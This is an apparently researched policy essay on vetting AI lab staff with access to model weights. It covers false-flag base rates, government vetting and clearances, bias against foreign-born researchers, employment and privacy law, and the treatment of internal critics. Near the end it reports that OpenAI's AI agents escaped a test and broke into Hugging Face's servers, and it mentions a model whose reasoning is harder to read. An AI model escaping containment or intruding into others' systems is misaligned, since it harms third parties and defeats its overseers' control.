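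A search of intelligence records would probably find few insiders, but its hits would be more likely to be correct than most flags. Suppose it flagged one in ten harmful people and one in a thousand harmless people. Among 400 people, 2 of them harmful, it would produce on average 0.2 correct hits and 0.4 false ones, so a third of its hits would be correct. It would still miss nine in ten harmful people, including nearly everyone who decides to steal for their own reasons.

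Just Security suggests that an agency could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would protect the agency's sources, but the lab couldn't tell a real warning from a case of mistaken identity. The lab should keep the person away from raw weights and press the agency to review its recommendation. Dismissing someone over a recommendation that may well be wrong would be hard to justify.

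Nevo proposes that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and DCSA, which runs most federal background investigations, design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent and notes that the process may need exceptions to employment law. Leaving the final decision to the employer, as the nuclear rules do, would suit a lab better than handing it to an agency.

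### Memorandum 11 and the offer of help

The US government has said it may help companies vet their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The deadline was 3 October. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", along with shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better security for data centres.

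The memorandum required the agencies to develop partnerships but left vetting optional. It doesn't specify which staff an agency would vet, which records it would search or what it would tell the employer, and it gives companies no right to demand anything.

No agency appears to have announced by early December that it was vetting lab staff, though an agency might well keep such an arrangement quiet. Feith was still asking for government vetting support in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, when he testified to the House intelligence committee after late July. A lab should therefore design its scheme to work without government vetting and add it if it becomes available.

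### The Senate letters and the reporting provision

Members of Congress have mostly tried to find out what the companies do. On 29 April 2026, senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the standard letter, in which the senators asked for answers by 26 May.

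The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach the weights, and how that number has changed. They also asked how many Chinese nationals have such access, which roles are closed to them, and whether the company would tell the government about a suspected theft. The number of people with access would be the most useful answer, because it would show whether a lab is closer to the 400 or the 20 in the example. The letter didn't ask how many people the companies' checks had flagged, or how many of those people had done anything wrong.

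*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later bill by Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would make some reporting compulsory for companies with defence AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices and who has access to weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a material weakness in a model within seven days.

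In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes a measure in the annual defence bill, presumably a version of the same proposal, that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). It still wasn't law on 2 November, when industry groups were asking Congress to add other measures to it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

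If the word "potential" meant that a lab had to report everyone its screen flagged, about 24 of every 25 names it sent to the Pentagon in the earlier example would belong to innocent people. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced in June, is more carefully worded in one respect, because its definition of a reportable incident requires "credible evidence" of an attempt to steal weights. With a threshold like that, mandatory reporting could produce the first consistent count of insider incidents at AI companies, which researchers badly need.

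Other proposals rely on voluntary guidance. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a Texas representative offered to the defence bill in June, would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting, monitoring and access controls within 180 days. Contractors would not have to follow the guidance. MeriTalk describes a bill that would give the NSA a similar task.

### Full clearances for lab staff

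A full clearance has the advantages of government vetting over a lab's own, and it also lets an employee read classified warnings. Nevo wants faster clearances for key staff so that they can read these warnings, which may be the best argument for clearances. A custodian who knows how a particular intelligence service approaches engineers is more likely to recognise an approach, and this helps even if the lab can't predict who will betray it.

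The first drawback is delay. High-risk investigations have recently taken an average of 148 days. If 400 people had to wait that long before starting sensitive work, the lab would lose about 162 person-years of that work, compared with about eight for 20 people.

A clearance rule would also limit a lab's access to talent, since agencies normally clear only US citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them will be citizens by now, so the rule would exclude a smaller share, but a lab could still lose some of its best people. Finding 20 citizens to look after files is much easier than staffing a whole research programme with citizens.

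Independence is harder to quantify. An agency that clears a lab's custodians can also suspend them, and the government already has disputes with labs. Vincent reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the AI agreements it announced in May 2026, after the two disagreed over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. No agency is known to have used clearances to pressure a lab, but one could easily do so by delaying paperwork, and this would be hard to prove.

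Clearance rules can also spread from guarding files to controlling research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, and a first look for itself at significant code-breaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules. There may be good reasons to restrict work that could break widely used encryption, but they are different from the reasons for vetting people who guard model weights.

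Feith argues against turning every promising start-up into a classified contractor, and would add stronger obligations only where a company receives secrets, sensitive contracts or other government access. Under the same principle, a lab would seek clearances only for some of its custodians and the few investigators who need classified warnings. The lab could pair each cleared custodian with a privately vetted one, so that a thief would need an accomplice who had passed a different set of checks. It should keep at least nine custodians without clearances, so that it could still follow the two-person rule if an agency suspended all the cleared ones.

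## Wrong suspicion and unequal burdens, above all on foreign-born staff

A clearance rule would keep most foreign staff away from the weights without anyone assessing them individually. A lab could also count foreign birth, citizenship or family ties against people in its own vetting. This might catch some spies, but staff with those ties would bear most of the false suspicion.

### The case for weighing foreign ties

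The best argument for weighing foreign ties is that they can expose even loyal staff to pressure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and Lyons told the Senate that those who refuse face imprisonment. If an engineer in California ignores that law, the police can still visit her parents in Wuhan, which makes her easier to coerce than an equally honest colleague whose family lives in Ohio.

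China also offers rewards. Lyons describes talent programmes that provide signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, plus housing, laboratory space and shares. He says his cases, including Linwei Ding's, are representative, but he doesn't count similar thefts by people with no connection to China.

One of his own examples weakens the case for screening by birthplace. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese wind-turbine maker, recruited Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer working in Austria for its American supplier AMSC, to hand over the software that controlled the turbines. AMSC lost more than a billion dollars in market value and over two-thirds of its jobs.

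The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports that the FBI was considering economic espionage charges against a former OpenAI engineer because it feared that he meant to offer company secrets to Saudi Arabia. If he did, questions about his foreign contacts would have been more useful than a rule about Chinese nationals.

Birthplace, citizenship and family ties also measure different things. China's intelligence law binds its citizens, and China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen who becomes an American is no longer Chinese under that country's law. But that person may still have relatives in China, and an American-born colleague who married a Chinese citizen may have in-laws there.

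### Spies by country of birth

The fullest public count of spies in the United States gives supporters of screening by birthplace some of their best evidence. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, including thieves of trade secrets. He works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration. He estimated that a person born in China had about a 1 in 404,000 chance each year of becoming an identified spy, 32 times the 1 in 13.1 million chance for someone born in the United States.

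More than half of the 1,485 people identified as spies had broken arms-export laws, many of them by sending weapons to people in Mexico. Excluding those cases, people born in China were 42 times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified as spies.

A lab can't apply either ratio to its own staff, because Chinese immigrants often work in science and engineering, while most native-born Americans never handle a secret worth stealing. A lab would need a comparison of people with the same job and access, and nobody has published one. The count also depends on where investigators look. It includes 17 China-born spies for 1990 to 2003 and 167 for 2004 to 2019. Chinese espionage probably grew in those years, but so did the government's efforts to find it. Nowrasteh adds that prosecutors may overlook spies for friendly countries, and that amateurs are easier to catch than professionals.

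Suppose 100 of the 400 people with access to a lab's weights were born in China, and 2 of the 400 would do harm. The table shows what the lab would achieve by excluding all 100, depending on how much riskier they are than their colleagues.

| Risk of staff born in China, compared with others | Harmful people excluded | Harmless people excluded | Chance that a theft is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
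| The same | 0.5 | 99.5 | 78% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 99.0 | 63% |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 98.5 | 37% |
| 32 times | 1.8 | 98.2 | 16% |

Even if the ratio for the whole population applied inside the lab, 98 of the 100 excluded people would be innocent. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who can move the raw files from 400 to 20 reduced the chance of a theft from 87 to 10 per cent without any screening. That is a larger reduction than any in the table, and everyone who lost raw access could continue their research.

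The table's figures also hold only if China doesn't adapt. Of the 276 people Nowrasteh counted as spying for China, 111, or 40 per cent, were born outside China, including 65 in the United States. If labs stopped hiring people born in China, Chinese intelligence services would have a reason to recruit more people born elsewhere. Many thieves also have no foreign sponsor. Excluding arms cases, 177 people acted for personal gain, for an American business or to expose secrets, about as many as the 175 who spied for China.

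Nowrasteh concludes that the government should keep excluding individuals who pose a threat, but that the danger doesn't justify a ban on immigration from China.

### Prosecutions that failed

Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, tested whether prosecutors treat suspects differently by race. He took a random sample of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015 and classified them by name, because court records rarely give a defendant's race. People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of the defendants up to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards.

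Prosecutors never proved espionage or any other serious crime against 21 per cent of the Chinese defendants, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. Some of these people may have been guilty, but the two rates should have been closer if prosecutors had waited for equally strong evidence in every case. Kim suggests that ambiguous evidence looks more convincing when it fits what an investigator already expects. He also considers the more innocent explanation that prosecutors charge some suspects early because they fear the suspects will flee. All four defendants in his sample who fled were of Chinese descent.

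Failed prosecutions explain little of Nowrasteh's ratio. If his data contained such cases at the rates Kim found, removing all of them would lower the ratio only from 32 to about 29. Differences in access and in who gets investigated could affect the ratio far more.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows what can happen when investigators focus on one country. Guo, Aloe and Hao counted 77 cases for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021, and nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though some of the rest were abroad or awaiting trial.

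When the department ended the initiative, the official in charge said he had found no prosecution based on bias, but the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. A lab could easily repeat the pattern. If it searches one group's paperwork for undeclared ties, it will find them in that group, much as the Energy Department's polygraph examiners found staff who had discussed confidential matters with their partners.

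### What suspicion costs

Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities around the time the China Initiative ended. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many people who think about leaving never go. Still, when scientists avoid applying for grants, American research loses directly, and this affected people nobody had accused.

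AI companies would have a lot to lose from a similar reaction. Just Security cites a finding by MacroPolo, a research group, that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad.

Researchers whom American labs turn away could join a company in London or Toronto rather than move to China. China still struggles to attract foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Any rejected researchers who do return to China would take their know-how with them, so excluding people to prevent leaks could cause some leaks.

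The earlier cost rule allows a rough comparison of the costs and benefits of dismissal. If losing an innocent researcher costs $5 million, dismissing the 100 people in the example would cost about $490 million. If a harmful insider would cause $100 million in losses, the dismissals would avert only about $180 million, even at the ratio of 32. They would avert more than they cost if expected losses exceeded about $270 million per insider, but restricting raw access should still come first.

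### What a wrongly flagged person loses

In May 2015, a dozen armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chairman of Temple University's physics department, at his home. As Kim recounts, prosecutors accused Xi of emailing colleagues in China plans for a secret device called a pocket heater. The university put him on leave, took away his chairmanship and barred him from speaking to some colleagues. Months later, prosecutors showed him the evidence. The plans turned out to be for a different device whose design was already public, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

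Prosecutors charged Sherry Chen, a US National Weather Service employee, with making false statements, partly because she told investigators that she had last seen a former classmate in "I think, 2011", when it was actually 2012. They dropped all the charges, but her supervisors fired her, saying she was untrustworthy. The Commerce Department, which runs the weather service, agreed in 2022 to pay her about $1.8 million.

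Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nine months in solitary confinement while facing 59 charges. He then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data and went home the same day.

Most of a lab's mistakes would be less serious than a wrongful imprisonment, but an engineer who suddenly loses access may also lose a project, a promotion and the trust of colleagues who notice. The engineer may never learn what the suspicion was, and can hardly prove that they are not a spy. An employee on an H-1B, a common type of work visa, who loses their job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A wrongful dismissal therefore harms them more than it would a citizen, and the lab should require stronger evidence before dismissing them.

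### Unequal results in clearances and record checks

US agencies don't routinely publish clearance refusals by race or country of birth, so outsiders can't tell how unequal the results are. The Defense Department's appeal board has held that applicants with close relatives in a hostile country bear a "very heavy burden" of showing that those ties are not a security risk. But the department cited foreign influence much less often than debt in the refusals it reported in 2017.

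Passing the investigation doesn't always end the suspicion. For years the State Department barred some diplomats with clearances from working in or on countries it thought they had risky ties to. Asian American diplomats complained that the department often restricted them because of their ancestry. In March 2023 the department announced that it would stop attaching such restrictions to clearances.

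Rules about criminal records disproportionately affect Black applicants. Shannon and colleagues (2017) estimated that 8 per cent of American adults had a felony conviction in 2010, but 33 per cent of Black men did. But stopping employers from asking about records does not necessarily help. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws removed the question from application forms. At employers that had asked the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more replies than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more after it. The gap probably grew because some employers used names that suggested race to guess who had a record.

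Doleac and Hansen (2020) compared places that adopted such laws at different times and found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by about 5 per cent. Burton and Wasser later corrected errors in the dates of the laws and found a similar effect in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but no clear effect in a larger one. The employment finding is therefore less secure than the finding from the experiment with applications.

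These studies concern low-wage jobs, but lab managers could make the same kind of guess. If they worry about foreign influence and can't ask anyone about it, they may judge by surnames. Asking every candidate for a sensitive job the same narrow questions gives managers less reason to guess.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

US export law already requires companies to treat some employees differently by nationality. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law counts this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export, which may require a licence. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee.

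The rule covers only controlled technology. A January 2025 regulation extended export controls to some model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even so, Just Security explains that someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon may receive controlled information from it, and nobody can be sure whether an answer contains such information before reading it.

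Defence contractors, chip makers and universities manage deemed exports with technology control plans. A plan records which technology is controlled, who may use it and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects it to cover management's commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-checks. A company with a good plan can let most foreign employees work normally and seek licences only for the few whose jobs involve controlled material.

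Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the technology might be diverted. The employee cannot do the controlled work until a decision arrives. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Under ITAR, a separate set of rules for weapons and other military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests, but not from access to models in general.

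ITAR also contains a test that depends less on nationality. Section 126.18 lets approved foreign companies share military technology with employees of other nationalities, and nationality alone does not bar access. The company can rely on a government clearance or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. An American lab can't rely on this exemption for its own staff, but it could use the same test.

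If a lab copied the ITAR test word for word, it would bring back much of the nationality rule the test was meant to replace. An engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, and under ITAR, substantive contacts create a presumption of risk. A lab should distinguish ordinary family contact from a paid post, an undeclared company or dealings with officials. This narrower test would still have covered Ding's start-up.

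Deemed-export rules are no substitute for insider screening, because they are designed to control which countries receive a technology. They don't cover native-born employees who steal it, and they stop applying to foreign employees who become permanent residents, even if those employees have relatives under threat.

### The licence order of June 2026

For a short period from 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

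The department was reportedly concerned about users, not insiders. Officials had heard that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

In a letter on 26 June, the department allowed approved partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

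Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers the order unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal left those questions open, and the department could issue a similar letter about another model.

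The order would have been a poorly targeted defence against insiders, because it covered a foreign engineer who could only send prompts to a model but not a citizen who could copy the weights. It could also have set a precedent for broader exclusion. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but left this out of an executive order that month because companies objected.

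### Reducing the errors

The lab can start by asking about specific ties instead of birthplace, and by asking everyone with the same access. It would ask most researchers about outside jobs, business interests and dealings with foreign officials. It could also ask custodians whether anyone could threaten a person close to them. If so, the lab might offer the custodian a research post on the same pay until the danger has passed. Discrimination law limits what a company can ask and do, but in principle the reason for the offer is the threat, and that reason applies equally to a native-born employee whose partner has family in Iran.

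Employees under pressure also need a safe way to ask for help. An engineer who expects to lose her job if she reports a threat against her parents has a strong reason to hide it, and her silence helps the recruiter. The lab could promise never to hold a prompt report of an approach against an employee, and have someone ready to contact the FBI for them.

When software or a colleague raises a concern, the first reviewer should see what the person did but not their name or country of birth. Someone who understands the technical material involved should then check whether that material was secret. A superconductor specialist could have spotted the mistake about Xi's plans before his arrest. The employee should see as much of the evidence as possible and have a chance to answer it, and investigators shouldn't treat a wrong date, like Chen's, as a lie without other evidence. If they find nothing,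 the lab should restore access, confirm in writing that the case is closed and tell any manager who knew about it.

The lab should also compare how often it flags different groups. Suppose that staff born in China are no more dangerous than their colleagues, but their foreign contacts set off so many alerts that the screen wrongly flags 20 per cent of these staff and 10 per cent of everyone else. About 2 per cent of the flags on staff born in China would then be correct, compared with about 4 per cent for the others. With 100 people in one group and 300 in the other, this difference in flag rates would probably show up in a single round of screening. The lab could then look for the question or alert that causes the difference, and drop it unless it has helped to find real misconduct.

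## Employment law, privacy and the protection of dissent

Few of the checks discussed so far are illegal outright, but many are lawful only if the lab tells the person first, waits for a reply or has a specific reason for suspicion. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where state rules add to the federal ones.

### Background checks and criminal records

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a lab pays an outside firm for a report on someone's character, finances or record. The lab must tell the person about the report in a separate document and get written permission. If it plans to reject them because of the report, it must first send them a copy, so they can point out errors such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name.

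California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds requirements for reports on character, reputation or way of life. The lab must also describe the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the person request a copy of the report, whether or not it hires them. The firm preparing the report generally can't include convictions more than seven years old, but this limit matters little to a lab because old convictions predict little.

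Both laws relax these duties when an employer suspects misconduct. A lab that notices a strange download can therefore hire an outside investigator without warning the suspect. Under the FCRA, it has to give the employee only a summary afterwards, and only if it acts on the findings. A lab also has fewer duties under both laws when its own staff do the checking, although in California it must usually give the person copies of any public records it collects.

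California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. A lab could therefore probably check the credit of the custodians of its model weights, though the evidence gives it little reason to.

Under California's Fair Chance Act, an employer can't ask about convictions until it has made a conditional job offer. It must then consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. Before withdrawing the offer, it must identify the conviction in writing and allow at least five business days for a reply. An employer following the research on reoffending would take similar steps even without the law.

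Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act also restricts rules that exclude one racial group more than others, unless the employer can show that the job requires them. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

### Polygraphs and health questions

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars a private lab from testing applicants or routinely testing staff. As an exception, a lab investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if that person had access to the missing material and the lab has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The lab must explain those grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand, and it can't punish the employee for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence. Polygraph research is least discouraging for this kind of use, where the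 questions concern a known event. Federal agencies may test some contractors' staff, so a lab's employees could face polygraphs under a classified partnership that the lab couldn't require itself.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical questions before a job offer. After an offer, a lab may ask medical questions only if it asks everyone entering the same job. California also requires the questions to be relevant to the work. To ask existing staff, the lab needs a job-related reason, such as evidence that someone can no longer work safely.

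These limits also cover some personality tests. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a questionnaire that can help diagnose mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer said it was only measuring personality traits. A lab that gave applicants a clinical test for psychopathy would therefore probably break the law. It can still ask former colleagues how an applicant handled rules, and it does not need to ask about a diagnosis to discipline someone who comes to work drunk.

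### Citizenship and national origin

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. A lab can't reserve custodian jobs for US citizens just because it thinks they are safer. It can do so only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. Export rules normally don't require it, since they treat permanent residents like citizens.

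People on temporary visas such as the H-1B don't have this protection against preferences based on citizenship, but Title VII forbids an employer to treat them worse because of where they or their families come from. Neither law specifically bans questions about foreign contacts. A lab that puts these questions only to engineers with Chinese names risks a discrimination claim, so it should ask everyone with the same access.

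Title VII has a national security exception for jobs that the government restricts by statute or executive order. A private lab can't invoke the exception by calling its own policy a matter of national security.

### Monitoring, personal phones and biometrics

Employers in California are largely free to monitor their own computers, but the state's main privacy law gives employees rights over the data they collect. The lab must tell staff what it collects and why, and collect only what it reasonably needs for that purpose. Staff can ask to see and correct their data, with exceptions for security. Regulations that apply from January 2027 add duties for employers who let software largely replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissal.

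Personal phones have stronger protection. California generally forbids employers to ask staff to show them personal accounts, including text and instant messages. An employer may ask for messages that it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, but may use them only for that investigation. A lab therefore needs a reason to suspect a particular person. Asking a whole team to unlock their phones because someone leaked a document would be much harder to justify.

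Illinois has the strictest biometric law. Before a lab scans a worker's fingerprints or face there, it must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and get a written release. Workers can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. A lab can avoid these requirements by using badges and codes instead, but colleagues can lend each other badges, as Linwei Ding's case showed.

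### Staff in London and the European Union

A lab can't apply its California rules unchanged in a London office. For most jobs in the United Kingdom, an employer can see only "unspent" convictions, those recent or serious enough that applicants can't legally withhold them. The data protection regulator also expects employers to assess the risks of monitoring before they start and to choose the least intrusive method that works.

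In the European Union, employers can process criminal records only where EU or national law allows it, and an employee's consent is rarely enough, because someone who fears for their job can't freely refuse. German works councils, which represent staff, have a say over monitoring software. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A lab could avoid many of these restrictions by giving raw access to weights only in countries where it can lawfully run the checks it wants, while staff elsewhere use the closed cluster.

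### Whether candidates should see the report

In his Senate testimony in April 2026, Lyons objected to ICRAA because it lets a candidate read the report. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", and that the law in effect prevents companies from making such assessments. He asked Congress to override the law and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. He also wanted these checks to be mandatory for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

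Letting applicants read what investigators found about them creates a security problem. Suppose an investigator links an applicant to a company that secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. If the applicant is an agent and reads this finding, the service learns that someone has identified its front company and can send the next applicant through another one.

But ICRAA allows the check, provided there is notice, consent and a copy of the report for the applicant. The firm can usually keep the names of the people it interviewed out of the file it shows the applicant. Overriding ICRAA alone would not produce the secrecy Lyons wants, because the FCRA also requires an employer to send an applicant a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting them. The FCRA's national security exception covers only federal agencies, so Congress would have to change that law too.

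The main argument against keeping reports secret from applicants is that applicants are best able to spot mistakes in them. An investigator may confuse two people whose Chinese names look identical in English, or mistake a cousin's employer for the applicant's. In the earlier example, a screen flagged 1.6 harmful people and 39.8 harmless ones. If seeing the evidence let half the harmless people clear themselves, the share of correct flags would rise from about 4 to 7 per cent. Some harmful people would also persuade the lab to clear them. If a quarter of them did, the share would still be nearly 6 per cent, but the lab would catch 1.2 harmful people instead of 1.6.

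The US government has faced disputes over security screening before. In the 1950s, the aeronautical engineer William Greene lost his job after the Navy withdrew his clearance, partly because of statements by informants he never questioned. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' employees more chance to see and challenge the evidence against them, with exceptions for some secret material.

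Just Security suggests a narrower override, limited to procedural rules and to defined sensitive AI jobs. That would keep ordinary applicants protected, but it wouldn't help a wrongly suspected custodian. Congress could let employers withhold sources and methods but require them to tell the person the substance of the allegation. An honest engineer who is told "We believe you have an undeclared post at this university" could try to disprove it without learning what led the investigator to suspect it. Where even that would expose a source, an independent lawyer with a security clearance could examine the evidence on the applicant's behalf.

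### What clearance holders can challenge

Internal procedures protect people with government clearances better than they protect most lab staff. Under a 1995 executive order, an agency that revokes a clearance must give written reasons as detailed as national security permits. The person can also request the supporting documents, hire a lawyer and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can limit these steps if they would endanger national security.

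Most American companies owe their staff nothing similar. Employment is usually "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

US employees have little scope to challenge the refusal of a security clearance in court. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was right. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are poorly placed to judge such risks. Lower courts have mostly applied the same reasoning to discrimination claims, though the Supreme Court has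 left room for constitutional claims.

*Egan* does not protect a lab's private vetting decisions. A researcher who believes the lab removed her access because she was born in Iran can ask a court, or an arbitrator if her contract requires one, to examine the lab's reasons. If the lab removes her because an agency refused her a clearance, a court will probably not examine the agency's reasons, but it can still ask whether the lab applied its clearance rule equally. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed an engineer of Iranian descent to argue that his employer had kept other engineers who lacked clearances, although he lost for lack of evidence. Government vetting could thus give a lab better information but leave its staff less able to correct any errors.

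### When dissent looks like a threat

A critic inside a lab may show several of the signs that insider threat programmes look for. She may be angry with management, talk to outside experts, and open files from other projects to check whether a safety problem is real. The SL5 draft repeats official guidance that lists continuing disgruntlement as a possible sign of trouble, and someone who thinks the company is endangering the public will probably stay disgruntled.

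Critical opinions are also too common at labs to single anyone out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A lab that treated signing as a warning sign could face a claim under California law, which forbids employers to control their employees' political activities.

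Broad screening can silence critics even if nobody intends it to. Nearly everyone breaks a minor rule sometimes, as the Energy Department's polygraph examiners discovered, so a manager with access to someone's full logs can usually find a reason to discipline them. If the manager checks only critics' logs, only critics will be disciplined, under rules that seem neutral. Seeing this happen once is enough for colleagues to start keeping their doubts to themselves.

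Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting model weights from espionage, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. He said that before his dismissal, interviewers questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company, and that the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI treated a warning about espionage as a reason to doubt the person who gave it.

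Employees who speak up can alert a lab to security problems before they cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

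### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, traces the investigation to a September article about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected that the three had passed design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team called them to meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt.

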